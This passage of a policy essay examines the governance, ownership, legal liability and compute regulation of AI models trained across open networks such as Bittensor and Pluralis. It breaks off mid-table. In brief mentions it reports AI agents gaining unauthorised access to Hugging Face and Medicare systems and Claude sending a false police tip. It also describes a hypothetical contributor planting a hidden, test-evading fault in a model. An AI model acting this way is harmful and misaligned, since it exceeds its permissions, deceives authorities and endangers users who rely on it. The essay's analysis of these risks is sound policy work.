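A simple model might have two slices that each hold a single number. The first slice multiplies its input by 6 and the second by 4, so the model multiplies by 24. The network then doubles the first number and halves the second, which gives 12 and 2, and the model still multiplies by 24. It next multiplies the first by 5 and divides the second by 5, which gives 60 and 0.4. A thief who copied the first slice when it was 12 and the second when it was 0.4 would have a model that multiplies by 4.8 instead of 24.

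Real slices contain matrices, which are grids of numbers. If *V* is the last matrix in one slice and *U* is the first in the next, the network picks a random matrix *T*, replaces *V* with *VT*, and replaces *U* with *T*⁻¹*U*. The changes cancel:

(*VT*)(*T*⁻¹*U*) = *VU*

The model therefore gives the same answers as before. The contributors then delete *T*. To join two slices from different times, a thief would need to know the combined effect of all the changes in between. In one 1-billion-weight model that Long and colleagues tested, the combined effect is a 2,048 by 2,048 grid of about 4.2 million unknown numbers.

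In tests, two small models predicted text almost exactly as well after 10,000 changes as before. Changing the slices every 30 seconds slowed the model's answers by about 3%, and using the method during training added 1.6% to the training time. A model assembled from mismatched slices was about as bad as an untrained one, and repairing it took at least 60% of the computation needed to train a model from scratch.

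That would stop most thieves, but it falls short of the standard Long set in 2024, when he defined a Protocol Model as one that nobody could extract with less computation than it would take to train it from scratch. Saving 40% of the computation might tempt a rival company that could nearly afford to train such a model anyway.

The protection also assumes that no attacker controls many machines. Suppose a network has seven slices with 15 copies of each, roughly as Pluralis-8B does, and assigns machines to slices at random. An attacker with 10 of the 105 machines would have about a 13% chance of holding every slice at the same moment, and slices taken at the same moment fit together. An attacker who failed could leave and try again. If the same 105 machines held 21 slices with five copies of each, ten machines could never cover them all at once. That would protect the contributors' property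 better, but with fewer copies of each slice, the network could more easily lose one when contributors left.

The technique is still at an early stage. Long and colleagues simulated the network on single machines, using models with no more than about 1.5 billion weights, and they didn't test attacks that exploit details such as timing. Pluralis-8B probably didn't use the technique, because the published version needs a particular kind of optimiser (the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights), and Avraham and colleagues trained the model with a different kind.

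Pluralis has since worked on removing some of the network's central parts. Its *What is Agora?* lists a September 2026 run, Pluralis-13B, in which contributors' machines passed data directly to one another instead of through central machines. The run was a systems test on 62.4 billion tokens, less than an eighth of what Pluralis-8B used.

Contributors to Pluralis-8B could see their ranking and a score for their work on a public dashboard. A network could later use such scores to divide ownership, but a score alone does not give contributors income, access or a vote.

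### What hidden weights cost outsiders

A Protocol Model's code, data and full change history could stay public. But Long and colleagues concede that their method rules out safety evaluations that require inspecting the weights, and that it could help people host harmful services "without fear of takedown or forensic analysis". They suggest that a varied group of participants monitor the model together and publish the results, so that outsiders can check its safety.

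Those participants would have a financial stake in the results, so an outside auditor might do better if contributors agreed to run its experiments on their slices and return only the measurements. A closed lab can show an auditor its whole model in confidence, but nobody in a working Protocol Model has the whole model, so the network would have to make contributors cooperate.

Hidden weights also make it harder to leave. A few contributors who lost a vote could sell their credentials but couldn't take the model with them, so they would depend much more on fair voting rules than people who can download their model do.

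### How Bittensor divides the work and the rewards

Bittensor shows how ownership by token works in practice, although its subnets don't use hidden weights in Long's sense. Each subnet is a separate market for one kind of work. Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, describe how the network divided new tokens within a subnet before a redesign in February 2025:

| Role | What the participant does | Share of new tokens |
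|---|---|---|
| Miner | Does the work, such as training a model or answering questions | 41% |
| Validator | Scores the miners' work | 41%, shared with delegators |
| Delegator | Puts tokens behind a validator | Part of that validator's share |
| Subnet owner | Sets up the subnet and writes its rules | 18% |

A delegator gets income without a direct say in the scores, though it can move its tokens to another validator.

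The ledger combines the validators' scores according to stake. For each miner, it finds the highest score that validators with at least half the stake support, and it cuts any higher score down to that level. Suppose one validator holds 60% of the stake and twenty others hold 2% each. If the large validator gives a miner 0.2 and the other twenty all give 0.8, the ledger treats all 21 scores as 0.2. In the opposite case, where the large validator gives 0.8 and the twenty give 0.2, nothing gets cut, and the miner's weighted score is

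0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56.

This rule stops a minority from inflating a friend's pay, but it doesn't restrain a validator with most of the stake. Validators also earn less when they score a miner above the agreed level, so in the first case the twenty small validators would lose income by insisting on 0.8, even if they were right.

How much this matters depends on the work. Yellow's *Bittensor’s Decentralized AI Network Is Growing, But Who Actually Controls It?* points out that validators' judgement counts for more when good work is hard to measure. Gauntlet tests whether an update improves predictions, which leaves fairly little room for opinion, but judging an open-ended research contest leaves a lot.

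### How concentrated the stake was

Lui and Sun collected 6.66 million daily records of stake, rewards and performance from 64 subnets, covering March 2023 to February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake. They held less than half in only three subnets. In more than half of the 64 subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets could have formed a majority. Larger and older subnets tended to be less concentrated.

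Rewards also followed stake more closely than performance. The table gives the correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means two things rise and fall together perfectly.

| | Stake and reward | Performance and reward |
|---|---|---|
| Validators | 0.80–0.95 | About 0.50 |
| Miners | 0.50–0.80 | 0.10–0.30 |

A strong link between stake and reward is partly intentional for validators, much as a shareholder with more shares gets a larger dividend. The link is more worrying for miners, because the network is supposed to pay them for useful work. But "performance" here mostly means how much validators agree with one another, so a miner whose excellent work they failed to recognise would count as a poor performer.

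The 90% figure probably overstates how concentrated control was. Most wallets belonged to miners, who often have little stake, so including them in the ranking makes validators look extremely rich. Among validators alone, the top 1% held about 66% of the stake in the median subnet, which is still very concentrated for a network that presents itself as decentralised.

One person can own many wallets, which would hide some of the concentration of ownership. A validator's stake can also include tokens from many delegators, who could withdraw them if they disliked its decisions.

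Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, another decentralised AI company, so they have some interest in finding fault with the market leader. However, they used public records, so others can repeat the calculation. The larger limitation is that their data end the day before Bittensor's redesign. The redesign gave each subnet its own token and created markets that influence how many new tokens each subnet receives, according to TAO Daily's *Recap of Bittensor’s Novelty Search*. Lui and Sun expected these changes to affect concentration, so their figures shouldn't be treated as current.

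### The quarrel with Covenant AI

On 9 April 2026, Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, announced that the company was leaving Bittensor. His main complaint was about who controlled the network's software upgrades, rather than about stake. Upgrades required keys held by three people, known as the Triumvirate, and Dare claimed that Bittensor's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, controlled all three in practice. Dare called the arrangement "decentralization theatre", according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre': Covenant AI exits Bittensor, TAO drops 15%* (2026).

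Dare accused Steeves of stopping the flow of new tokens to Covenant's three subnets and withdrawing support for their infrastructure. He also said Steeves had taken away the company's power to moderate its own chat channels and timed large token sales to pressure it.

Steeves denied most of this the next day. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) reports that he said he could not stop the payments and had no privileges beyond those of any other holder. He said he had sold some of his tokens in Covenant's subnets because the subnets weren't running, and that the sales came to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He admitted temporarily preventing Dare from deleting posts that Steeves described as honest criticism. He didn't respond to the claim that he controlled the Triumvirate.

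Both men could be partly right about the payments. Since the redesign, selling a subnet's token can reduce how many new tokens the subnet receives. A large holder can therefore cut a team's income without a special key. Steeves acknowledged that his sales had this effect, but said that anyone's would.

The price of TAO, Bittensor's main token, fell from $338 to $285 within two hours. The Defiant's *TAO Tanks 20% as Major Subnet Developer Accuses Bittensor Founder* reports a later low of about $253, a fall of roughly 25% that cut the token's total market value by nearly $900 million. The token of the subnet that trained Covenant-72B fell almost 63% in a day.

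A prominent member of the community then accused Dare of selling subnet tokens worth 37,000 TAO, about $11 million at that day's prices, as he left. When The Defiant reported the accusation, nobody had independently verified it and Dare hadn't addressed it.

Bittensor's ledger could settle some of these claims.

| Claim | What the ledger can settle |
|---|---|
| Steeves stopped payments to the subnets | Whether payments stopped, and whether someone used the network's special keys to stop them |
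| Steeves made large sales | The size and timing, if the wallets are known to be his |
| Dare sold 37,000 TAO worth of tokens | The same, if the wallets are known to be his |
| Steeves sold in order to punish Covenant | Nothing about his motive |
| Steeves limited Dare's control of the chat | Nothing, because this happened on Discord |
| Steeves controls the Triumvirate | Which keys approved a change, but not why their holders agreed |

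Bittensor's documentation supports part of Dare's broader complaint. Bittensor had described the Triumvirate as trusted developers appointed by the Opentensor Foundation, and had called this a "centralized model" that it intended to replace. Bittensor's undated *Governance* page adds that the foundation owned the three keys and that token-holders had no on-chain vote. This doesn't prove that Steeves told the Triumvirate what to do. But if Bittensor promised contributors that no single organisation was in control, as Dare says it did, it was wrong to do so.

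### What has changed since

A week before Covenant left, the Opentensor Foundation gave nine of Bittensor's main code repositories to a new organisation, Latent 11. According to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's Two-Front Governance Crisis* (2026), the transfer was presented as decentralisation but put one organisation in charge of the only software people use to connect to the network.

Steeves responded to the dispute by proposing to tie subnet ownership to locked tokens. If an owner unlocked its tokens, investors would see well in advance that it might soon sell, and they could support another team. TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet* reports that a takeover would require 10% "conviction", Bittensor's term for this support, in a subnet more than a year old.

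The proposal would protect investors from a sudden exit like Covenant's. It would give less protection to a team in conflict with a rich investor, who could lock enough tokens to replace the team. Takeovers couldn't begin until someone with the network's special keys enabled them.

A separate plan would replace the Triumvirate's direct control with votes. An early draft relied on proposers whom the Opentensor Foundation mostly controlled, according to TAO Daily's *Church of Rao Calls for Broader Community Input*. Bittensor's *Governance* (2026) describes a later version with two stages. In the first, a selected group of up to 20 proposes changes, and the Triumvirate approves or rejects them. In the second, two groups of 16 review the approved changes.

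The 16 largest eligible stakeholders fill one of those groups, so the plan gives rich token-holders a formal check on the Triumvirate. Learn Bittensor says that changes to the Triumvirate's membership go through the same governance system. If so, its three members would apparently have a say in their own removal.

It isn't clear whether this system is in use. Taostats' *Governance* (2026) described the code as unfinished on 11 June. Bittensor's page, last edited on 19 June, gives 24 June as the starting date, but the undated page still says there is no voting. The undated page may be out of date, which would explain the conflict.

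### How companies compare

Formal power can differ from real power in a company too. In November 2023, the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The board had the legal right to do this, but nearly all of the company's employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, its largest investor, offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

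Covenant's departure had a similar but smaller effect. Covenant could not outvote Bittensor's leadership, but it hurt Bittensor badly by leaving, and Steeves proposed new ownership rules the same night. Threatening to leave worked better for Altman's supporters because OpenAI could hardly continue without its staff, while Bittensor had more than a hundred other subnets.

In October 2025, OpenAI restructured its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' returns. The non-profit held about 26% of the shares but kept the power to appoint the company's board. Here too, control doesn't match the share of income, but this is deliberate, so that the investors who hold most of the shares can't choose the directors.

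Anthropic separates ownership from governance more sharply. Under the plan it published in 2023, a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, would gradually gain the right to choose most of the board. The trustees can in principle put safety ahead of profit without losing money. However, a large enough majority of shareholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, so investors can still take back control.

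Neither arrangement gives users or the wider public a vote. Bittensor lets anyone buy in and leaves a better public record of who moved money and when. OpenAI published only a summary of an outside law firm's investigation into Altman's dismissal. But the documents describing Bittensor's Triumvirate and planned voting groups list no seats reserved for people without a financial interest.

### Limiting the power of large holders

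Lui and Sun propose capping each wallet's stake at the 88th percentile of all wallets, so the ledger would not count anything above that level. When they applied the cap to past records, the share of wallets needed for a majority rose from 1–2% to about 20%.

The calculation assumes that large holders would not react to the cap. Someone with 1,000 tokens could get around a cap of 10 by splitting them among 100 wallets. Lui and Sun also tried reducing the weight of large holdings gradually, in one version by counting the square root of each wallet's stake. The square-root version rewards splitting even more. A holding of 100 tokens would count as 10 in one wallet but as 100 if split evenly among 100 wallets. Registration fees would make splitting less attractive but would also keep out people with little money.

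Paying more for performance would take away some of large stakeholders' direct advantage but leave them much of their influence over who gets paid. Lui and Sun's strongest version of this change nearly removed the link between a miner's stake and its rewards. It tied rewards much more closely to the trust that validators placed in the miner, but large stakeholders decide most of that trust.

Giving each person one vote would directly address the influence of wealth, but the network would have to tell individual people apart. Avraham and colleagues counted 330 contributed machines and 176 operators in the Pluralis-8B run, and they didn't know many of the operators. Giving one vote to each machine or account instead would favour people who have several.

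Checking passports would prevent most duplicate votes, but it would also exclude people without documents and end the anonymity that attracts many contributors. Iris scans and other biometric checks don't require a passport, but somebody has to run them and protect the data. None of these checks stops people from selling their votes. Equal votes might also drive away the largest contributors, since someone who supplied $1 million of chips would have no more say than someone who lent a gaming computer for a week.

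A network's founders can also plan to transfer power to its community, an approach BlockchainGov (2026) calls "exit to community" in *The BlockchainGov Newsletter #36*. Founders usually cash out by selling their company or listing it on a stock exchange. Under this approach, they would hand it over to its users and workers, perhaps through a cooperative, a federation, a token system or a purpose trust (a trust that serves a stated goal instead of named beneficiaries). Anthropic's trust is also a purpose trust, but it was not designed to give users or workers ownership.

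The fullest guide is *How to Exit to Community*, a book BlockchainGov published in August 2026. Merk, De Filippi and colleagues draw on 14 attempts by blockchain projects to give up central control. They cover legal structures, voting mechanisms and ways to measure progress, and warn that many projects have handed out tokens while "founders still hold the keys". Fourteen cases can suggest what tends to go wrong, but are too few to show how often a particular design succeeds.

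Such a plan also depends on founders who are willing to give up control, or on contributors with enough influence to make them. Contributors have the most influence before they supply their computers. They could refuse to join until the founders set a date for giving up the keys and agree to a way of replacing key-holders without the key-holders' consent.

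## Who answers in law when harm is done

It is unclear whether founders can give up legal responsibility for a network by giving up control of it, partly because California, New York and the European Union wrote their rules on advanced AI with companies in mind. Each law applies to a developer or a provider, so it requires nothing unless somebody fits that description.

### What frontier labs have to do

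California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers any person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a model using more than a certain amount of computation, according to the text in the AI law database AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). These developers must publish a short report with each new model, including a way to contact them.

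Large developers have heavier duties. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish summaries of their risk assessments. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. A catastrophic risk is the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

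All frontier developers have to report "critical safety incidents". Most kinds involve death, injury or a catastrophe, so the false tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police would probably not have qualified.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that brought New York's RAISE Act closely into line with SB 53 and gave the state's Department of Financial Services the power to write further rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the amendments also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, so a developer now risks up to $1 million the first time it breaks the law and up to $3 million after that.

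New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) goes further than California's law by requiring a large developer to file a statement that names three people whom officials can contact. A privately held developer must also list everyone who owns 5% or more of it.

The EU's AI Act covers much smaller models. The provider of a general-purpose model must document it, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above a higher threshold, the provider must also test it, reduce the risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, but not these duties.

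| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Training computation | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over about 10²³; over 10²⁵ for systemic risk |
| Heavier duties for | Developers with revenue over $500 million | The same | Providers of models with systemic risk |
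| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 in the same case | "Without undue delay", for systemic risk only |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million, large developers only | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Open-source exemption | None | None | Partial, and not for systemic risk |

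Congress could override both state laws, and SB 53 provides that it will give way if Congress does so. A bipartisan House draft would have suspended state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would also override state laws, but would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Congress was still deadlocked at the end of that month.

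### The White House commitment

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. The accord says it may make sense to turn these steps into law "over time".

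Trump called the safety commitments between the White House and major AI developers "morally binding". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no mechanism for enforcing them. Duball also noted that Trump's list of agencies that would deal with problems left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers with false promises. Görgen objects that no public authority will receive the audits. In Bovens's terms, the companies will explain themselves to their own boards, and nobody outside can impose a consequence.

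California's SB 53 could unintentionally give promises of outside audits some legal force. It penalises a large developer that doesn't follow its own published safety plan, so if a lab wrote the audits into that plan and then skipped them, the state could take it to court.

The accord is of no use to a permissionless network, because the network may have no board to receive a report and no president to sign on its behalf.

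### Applying the laws to a model trained by strangers

Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, roughly a two-hundredth of the American threshold, so neither state law covers it. That is nearly five times the level at which the Commission's guidelines normally treat a language model as general-purpose, but only about a twentieth of the level for systemic risk. On the estimate given earlier, even its announced successor, a trillion-weight model, would fall about a third short of the systemic-risk level.

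The EU's basic rules therefore probably apply to Covenant-72B if someone offers it in Europe. The Act defines a provider as a person or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, even for free. Under the guidelines, the provider of a joint project will usually be the coordinator, though it could be the group itself. Covenant AI is the obvious candidate because it coordinated the run, fine-tuned the model and put its name on it.

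The open-source exemption would relieve Covenant AI of the duties to write technical documentation and to inform companies that build on its model. The exemption covers models released under a free licence with public weights and information about their design. Covenant AI would still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data.

A Protocol Model couldn't use the exemption because its weights are secret and users pay for access. These features are meant to make ownership valuable, but they would also bring more regulation, at least where officials could find a provider.

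The American laws would be harder to apply if a network ever reached 10²⁶ operations. SB 53 applies only to a person who trained the model or started its training, and who also used, or intended to use, that much computing power. If 1,000 contributors shared a run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations equally, each would have used 2 × 10²³, far below the threshold. California would have to argue that whoever started the run had "used" the other contributors' computers.

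The argument is easier under New York's Act, which defines a person to include any "group of persons acting in concert". Strangers who run the same software to improve the same model arguably fit. But the penalties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. A network that issued $100,000 in tokens a day would issue $36.5 million a year, and it isn't clear that newly created tokens count as revenue. Such a network could therefore train a frontier model and ignore every duty in the Act without owing a penalty.

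Kryś and colleagues worry about a more ordinary kind of evasion, in which one developer could divide a large run among several cloud companies, none of which would see its full size. The total would still count under the law, but officials might never learn of it.

### How courts have treated networks without a company

Courts have more experience with cryptocurrency than with AI. Several American cases concern decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), in which token-holders make decisions by voting.

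In *CFTC v. Ooki DAO*, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission sued the community behind an unlicensed trading service. The founders had run the service through a company, then transferred control to token-holders. One founder had told the community that, after the transfer, the founders could do nothing if regulators asked them to comply. But the founders still settled for $250,000, and the agency delivered its lawsuit against the community through the help chat on the service's website and a post on its forum.

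In June 2023, a federal court in California found the DAO itself liable as an unincorporated association and ordered it to pay a $643,542 penalty and take down the website. A claimant could sue an AI network in the same way, without naming each participant. However, the DAO never appeared in court to defend itself, so the court ruled by default, and a court hearing a contested case might be more cautious. Winning against an association also doesn't guarantee payment, because someone with the keys has to hand over the tokens.

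*Samuels v. Lido DAO* increased the legal risk for individual token holders. Andrew Samuels lost money on tokens of Lido, a service that pools cryptocurrency to earn rewards, and sued the DAO and four investment firms that held its tokens. In November 2024, the judge ruled that Lido could be a general partnership, in which each partner is personally liable for the debts of the business. He let the claims proceed against three of the firms, which Samuels said had taken a meaningful part in running Lido, and dismissed those against the fourth.

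This was an early ruling on whether the allegations, if true, would be enough to support the claim. It suggests that holding a token doesn't by itself make someone a partner, but that helping to govern might. That is a bad incentive for an AI network, because a token-holder who studies each safety proposal and votes on it could face more legal risk than one who takes no part in governance.

*Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* concerned Tornado Cash, a service that mixes users' cryptocurrency to hide where it came from. The Treasury had sanctioned the service after North Korean hackers used it to launder stolen funds. In November 2024, a federal appeals court ruled that the part of the code nobody could change was not property under the sanctions law, because nobody owned it or could keep others from using it. *Smart Contracts, Privacy Tools and Sanctions Law Explained* (Basis Desk, 2026)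 summarizes the ruling as protecting contracts without administrators' keys. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

A network could argue that its finished model is equally ownerless, but its case would be weaker because each copy of a model sits on a machine whose owner can delete it. The case would be weaker still for a Protocol Model whose participants can vote to change it. The ruling also limited only what the Treasury could do under one law, and it gave no immunity to the people who wrote the code.

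Prosecutors charged one of those people, Roman Storm, with conspiring to launder money, evade sanctions and run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. In August 2025, a New York jury convicted him on the last charge and couldn't agree on the other two. In March 2026, prosecutors asked to retry him that October on the two undecided charges, while Storm was asking the judge to throw out the conviction.

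The service ran without him, but prosecutors pointed to the profits he and his partners made and to their continued work, such as maintaining the website that most people used to reach the service. An AI developer who keeps running a network's access point, earns money from it and knows that criminals are using it has more reason to worry than one who publishes weights and has no further involvement. However, no statute requires a licence to serve a model, as one does to transmit money.

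### Following one claim

Suppose a small company sells an app that gives the public advice about medicines. It built the app on a model that a permissionless network trained and published. One contributor had planted a hidden fault in the model, and the app wrongly tells a woman in California that two drugs are safe to take together. She takes them and is permanently disabled. A court puts her loss at $5 million.

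Her claim against the app company would probably succeed. The company chose the model, sold the advice and could have tested it on well-known drug interactions. It couldn't avoid liability by saying that the model had acted on its own, because California has barred that defence since January 2026 for anyone who developed, modified or used the AI. But if the company had $1 million of insurance and almost nothing else, she would still be $4 million short.

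She could next sue the network's founding company. If the company had fine-tuned the model and released it under its own name, as Covenant AI did, she could argue that it should have looked for hidden faults first. The licence probably requires users to accept the model as it is, but she never agreed to it. She would need to show that reasonable testing would have found the fault, which is difficult if the saboteur designed the fault to escape testing. Her claim would be much stronger if the company had done no safety tests.

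The validator's operator accepted the harmful update only after checking that it improved the model's predictions, as the network required. A court might well decide that the operator owed her no further duty. If the founding company also ran the validator, this would be further evidence against the company.

The saboteur owes her full damages but is the hardest to find. The public ledger would help a little if the saboteur had sold tokens through an exchange that checks its customers' identities, because a court could order the exchange to disclose the name. A careful saboteur, or one working for a foreign government, would have avoided such an exchange. The honest contributors did nothing wrong, and under California law, payment for services doesn't by itself make someone a partner.

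The remaining possible defendants are the token-holders. In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), users of what later became Ooki DAO lost $1.7 million when a hacker tricked one of the developers. A court allowed them to sue token-holders for negligence as possible partners. If the woman found an investment fund that held 2% of the network's tokens and voted regularly, she could make the same argument against it. A partner can be liable for the whole debt, so the fund might owe $4 million, although its proportionate share would be $80,000. She would normally have to pursue the network's own assets first. If the fund paid, it could try to recover the excess from other partners, but it might be unable to identify them. The claim would be weak on a network like Bittensor, where ordinary holders had no binding vote.

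She therefore has the best chance of recovering damages from the two companies, and the less the network relied on a founding company, the less she would recover. The law elsewhere is similar. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and doesn't require an injured person to prove carelessness. Free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into a product is liable for its defects.

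### Labs can escape too

Defenders of open networks can fairly reply that a large company can be easy to identify but still hard to hold responsible. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The claimants rely on California's computer-crime law and argue that the agents' autonomy is no excuse, but the case has not yet established that OpenAI must pay anyone. Anthropic told prospective investors that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and that it wasn't clear which laws would apply.

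The new California and New York laws do little for victims. Neither gives people harmed by a model a right to sue for violations, and New York's expressly preserves a developer's right to blame someone else. Both states exempt incident reports from public-records laws. The penalties are also small. By OpenAI's own figures, reviewing its agents' unauthorised access for two days cost more than California's largest penalty for one violation. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, wants "robust legal liability" because the public currently bears the costs of the labs' unsafe decisions.

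Late disclosure also makes lawsuits harder, since people can't sue over an intrusion they haven't heard of. OpenAI's delay in telling Australia about the Medicare intrusion is an example.

Even so, someone suing a lab has advantages that the woman in the example lacks. A judge can order the lab to hand over its test results and emails, make its staff testify under oath and seize its assets if it refuses to pay. Judges have these powers whether or not Congress passes an AI law. A network's ledger might provide better evidence of who submitted an update and when, but a plaintiff would still need someone to question about why nobody tested the model.

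### Giving a network someone to sue

Some of this gap is fairly easy to close. Wyoming has allowed blockchain communities with at least 100 members to register as a "decentralized unincorporated nonprofit association" since July 2024. The association can own property, sign contracts and appear in court, and its members aren't personally liable for its debts just because they belong to it.

That would remove the penalty for voting responsibly that *Samuels* seems to create. It suits a network that pays contributors for their work, because the association may pay for services. But it may not distribute profits, so Long's plan to give contributors a share in a valuable model would need another legal form. Limited liability also shifts the loss back to the victim if the association has no money. The woman with the $4 million shortfall could sue the association, but it might have nothing to pay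 her with.

One remedy is to require AI developers to carry insurance, as the legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed, so that the price of a policy reflects the danger of the model. An insurer would want to know who runs the validator, how the network tests for backdoors and who can withdraw a bad version. It might refuse to cover a network that couldn't provide this information. The insurer's requirements would bring back some central control, though the network would have chosen to accept them by contract.

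A network could also post a bond. If it set aside 5% of $100,000 in daily rewards, it would need 1,000 days to save the $5 million in the example. The bond would have to be in dollars or something equally stable, because a disaster would probably destroy the value of the network's own token. When Covenant AI left Bittensor, a $5 million bond in the token of Covenant-72B's subnet would have shrunk to about $1.85 million in a day.

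Neither device would cover the losses from a catastrophe. Saving $1 billion, the threshold for catastrophic damage in SB 53, would take more than 500 years at the same rate, and few labs could find an insurer willing to cover unlimited losses. American nuclear operators pool a similar risk. Each carries its own insurance, and all of them contribute if an accident costs more than that insurance covers. AI networks and labs could do the same, though the careful ones would have to be willing to pay for others' mistakes.

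Lawmakers could give a network's contributors a reason to form an insured legal entity without having to find them. They could require any company that sells a product built on a model either to show that a solvent party is liable for harm the model causes or to insure the whole risk itself. The company would then have to use a model from a bonded network or a lab, or buy a much more expensive policy. Such a rule wouldn't affect a criminal who downloads the weights, but an unregistered network would lose many of its paying customers.

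## Racing, pauses and international limits

A developer that fears a lawsuit may test its model for longer, but it may release the model anyway if it also fears losing to a rival. Long expects joint training to remove that fear because, if contributors together have more computing power than any single company, a developer will do better by taking a share in the joint model than by competing with it.

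### Would joint training end the race?

The network would first have to outgrow the labs, which Epoch AI doesn't expect this decade, though enough chips exist in principle. At the end of 2025, the world had the equivalent of about 15.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, and the largest data centres each held about 300,000, less than 2% of the total.

But one company can own many data centres. Goodman cites an estimate that four companies own more than 70% of the world's AI computing power, an average of at least 17.5% each. A network without them would have at most 30%, and would need nearly 60% of that to match the average of the four. Training over the internet is also less efficient. Epoch AI roughly extrapolates that a network of 10,000 contributors would need six times as much computation as a data centre. At that ratio, the network couldn't match the average of the four even with every remaining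 chip.

The largest companies would therefore have to join. Long points out that they could, since a big data centre can contribute to a network. But a lab would join only if it expected a share of the joint model to be worth more than a model of its own.

Better methods for training over slow connections may not help the network catch up, because labs can use them too. Kryś and colleagues expect the leading companies to adopt any useful innovation quickly. Google DeepMind and Meta have already done significant research on such methods.

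Networks might also race one another. Prime Intellect, Nous Research and Pluralis each have their own network, and all need chips and money. Long expects contributors to choose the models that promise the highest return, which he sees as an advantage because it rewards useful models made cheaply. That preference would also draw contributors away from a network that spent three months on safety tests before paying anyone.

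Even if one network absorbed all its rivals, development might not slow down. Long wants to train models far larger than today's, and contributors would lose income with every month of delay. Sharing a model also wouldn't satisfy a government that wanted a military advantage, because rival governments would have the same model.

### Limits through computing power

Governments could instead control computing power to limit how fast anyone develops AI. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, explains why computing power is easier to control than data or algorithms. Large training runs need buildings and electricity that outsiders can detect, governments can restrict who buys advanced chips, and inspectors can count computing operations. Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel make the most advanced chips.

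A government can require developers to report any training run above a certain size, then inspect the site. At present, the European, British and American systems rely on figures that developers report themselves. Ansari assesses 20 ways to monitor or enforce limits, including these:

| Method | What it could show | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing records | Who used how many chips, and for how long | Usable now |
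| Power monitoring | That a large site is running, though not whether it is training AI | Usable now |
| Inspections | Which chips are in a building | Usable now, but slow |
| A chip registry | Who owns each advanced chip | Needs some engineering |
| Meters inside chips | How many operations each chip has performed | Needs 18 months to 4 years of development, then about 4 years to spread |
| Proof of training | That a declared run followed the agreed rules | Needs research |

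Ansari finds that an international treaty would depend most on the least developed methods. Meters could take five and a half to eight years to come into wide use, and by then China may make more of its own advanced chips. According to a model Ansari cites, very strict export controls could speed up that shift by giving the excluded country a stronger reason to build its own industry.

### What internet training changes

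Kryś and colleagues estimate that the largest training runs need well over 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 households use. By Long's figures, eight H100 chips draw about 5.5 kilowatts, as much as four or five households. Officials looking for large sites would not notice a network's individual contributors.

Epoch AI concludes that networks limit which models regulation can reach, at least where officials rely on training taking place in large data centres. A rule for the very largest models would still work, because nobody can yet train one on scattered machines. A rule for smaller models would bind companies but not a network able to train models of that size, and networks are becoming able to train larger models. In 100 days of training, a network as large as Folding@home at its peak could reach twice the training compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Ansari thinks even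 frontier training could become hard to detect within a decade.

Spreading chips out doesn't reduce the number a training run needs, though. Covenant-72B's contributors used data-centre chips, so a chip registry could have covered them even if power monitoring couldn't. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect export controls to remain useful, and suggest extending them to fast memory and to the equipment that connects chips within a machine. These controls would fail only if networks could train strong models on ordinary home computers.

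### A six-month pause

Suppose five labs in two countries agree to stop training more capable models for six months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes what such an agreement would need. Each lab would have to stop under the same conditions and be able to verify that the others had stopped. The labs would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who resolves disputes.

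Now suppose that the most capable models come instead from one open network with 1,000 contributors.

| | Five labs | Open network |
|---|---|---|
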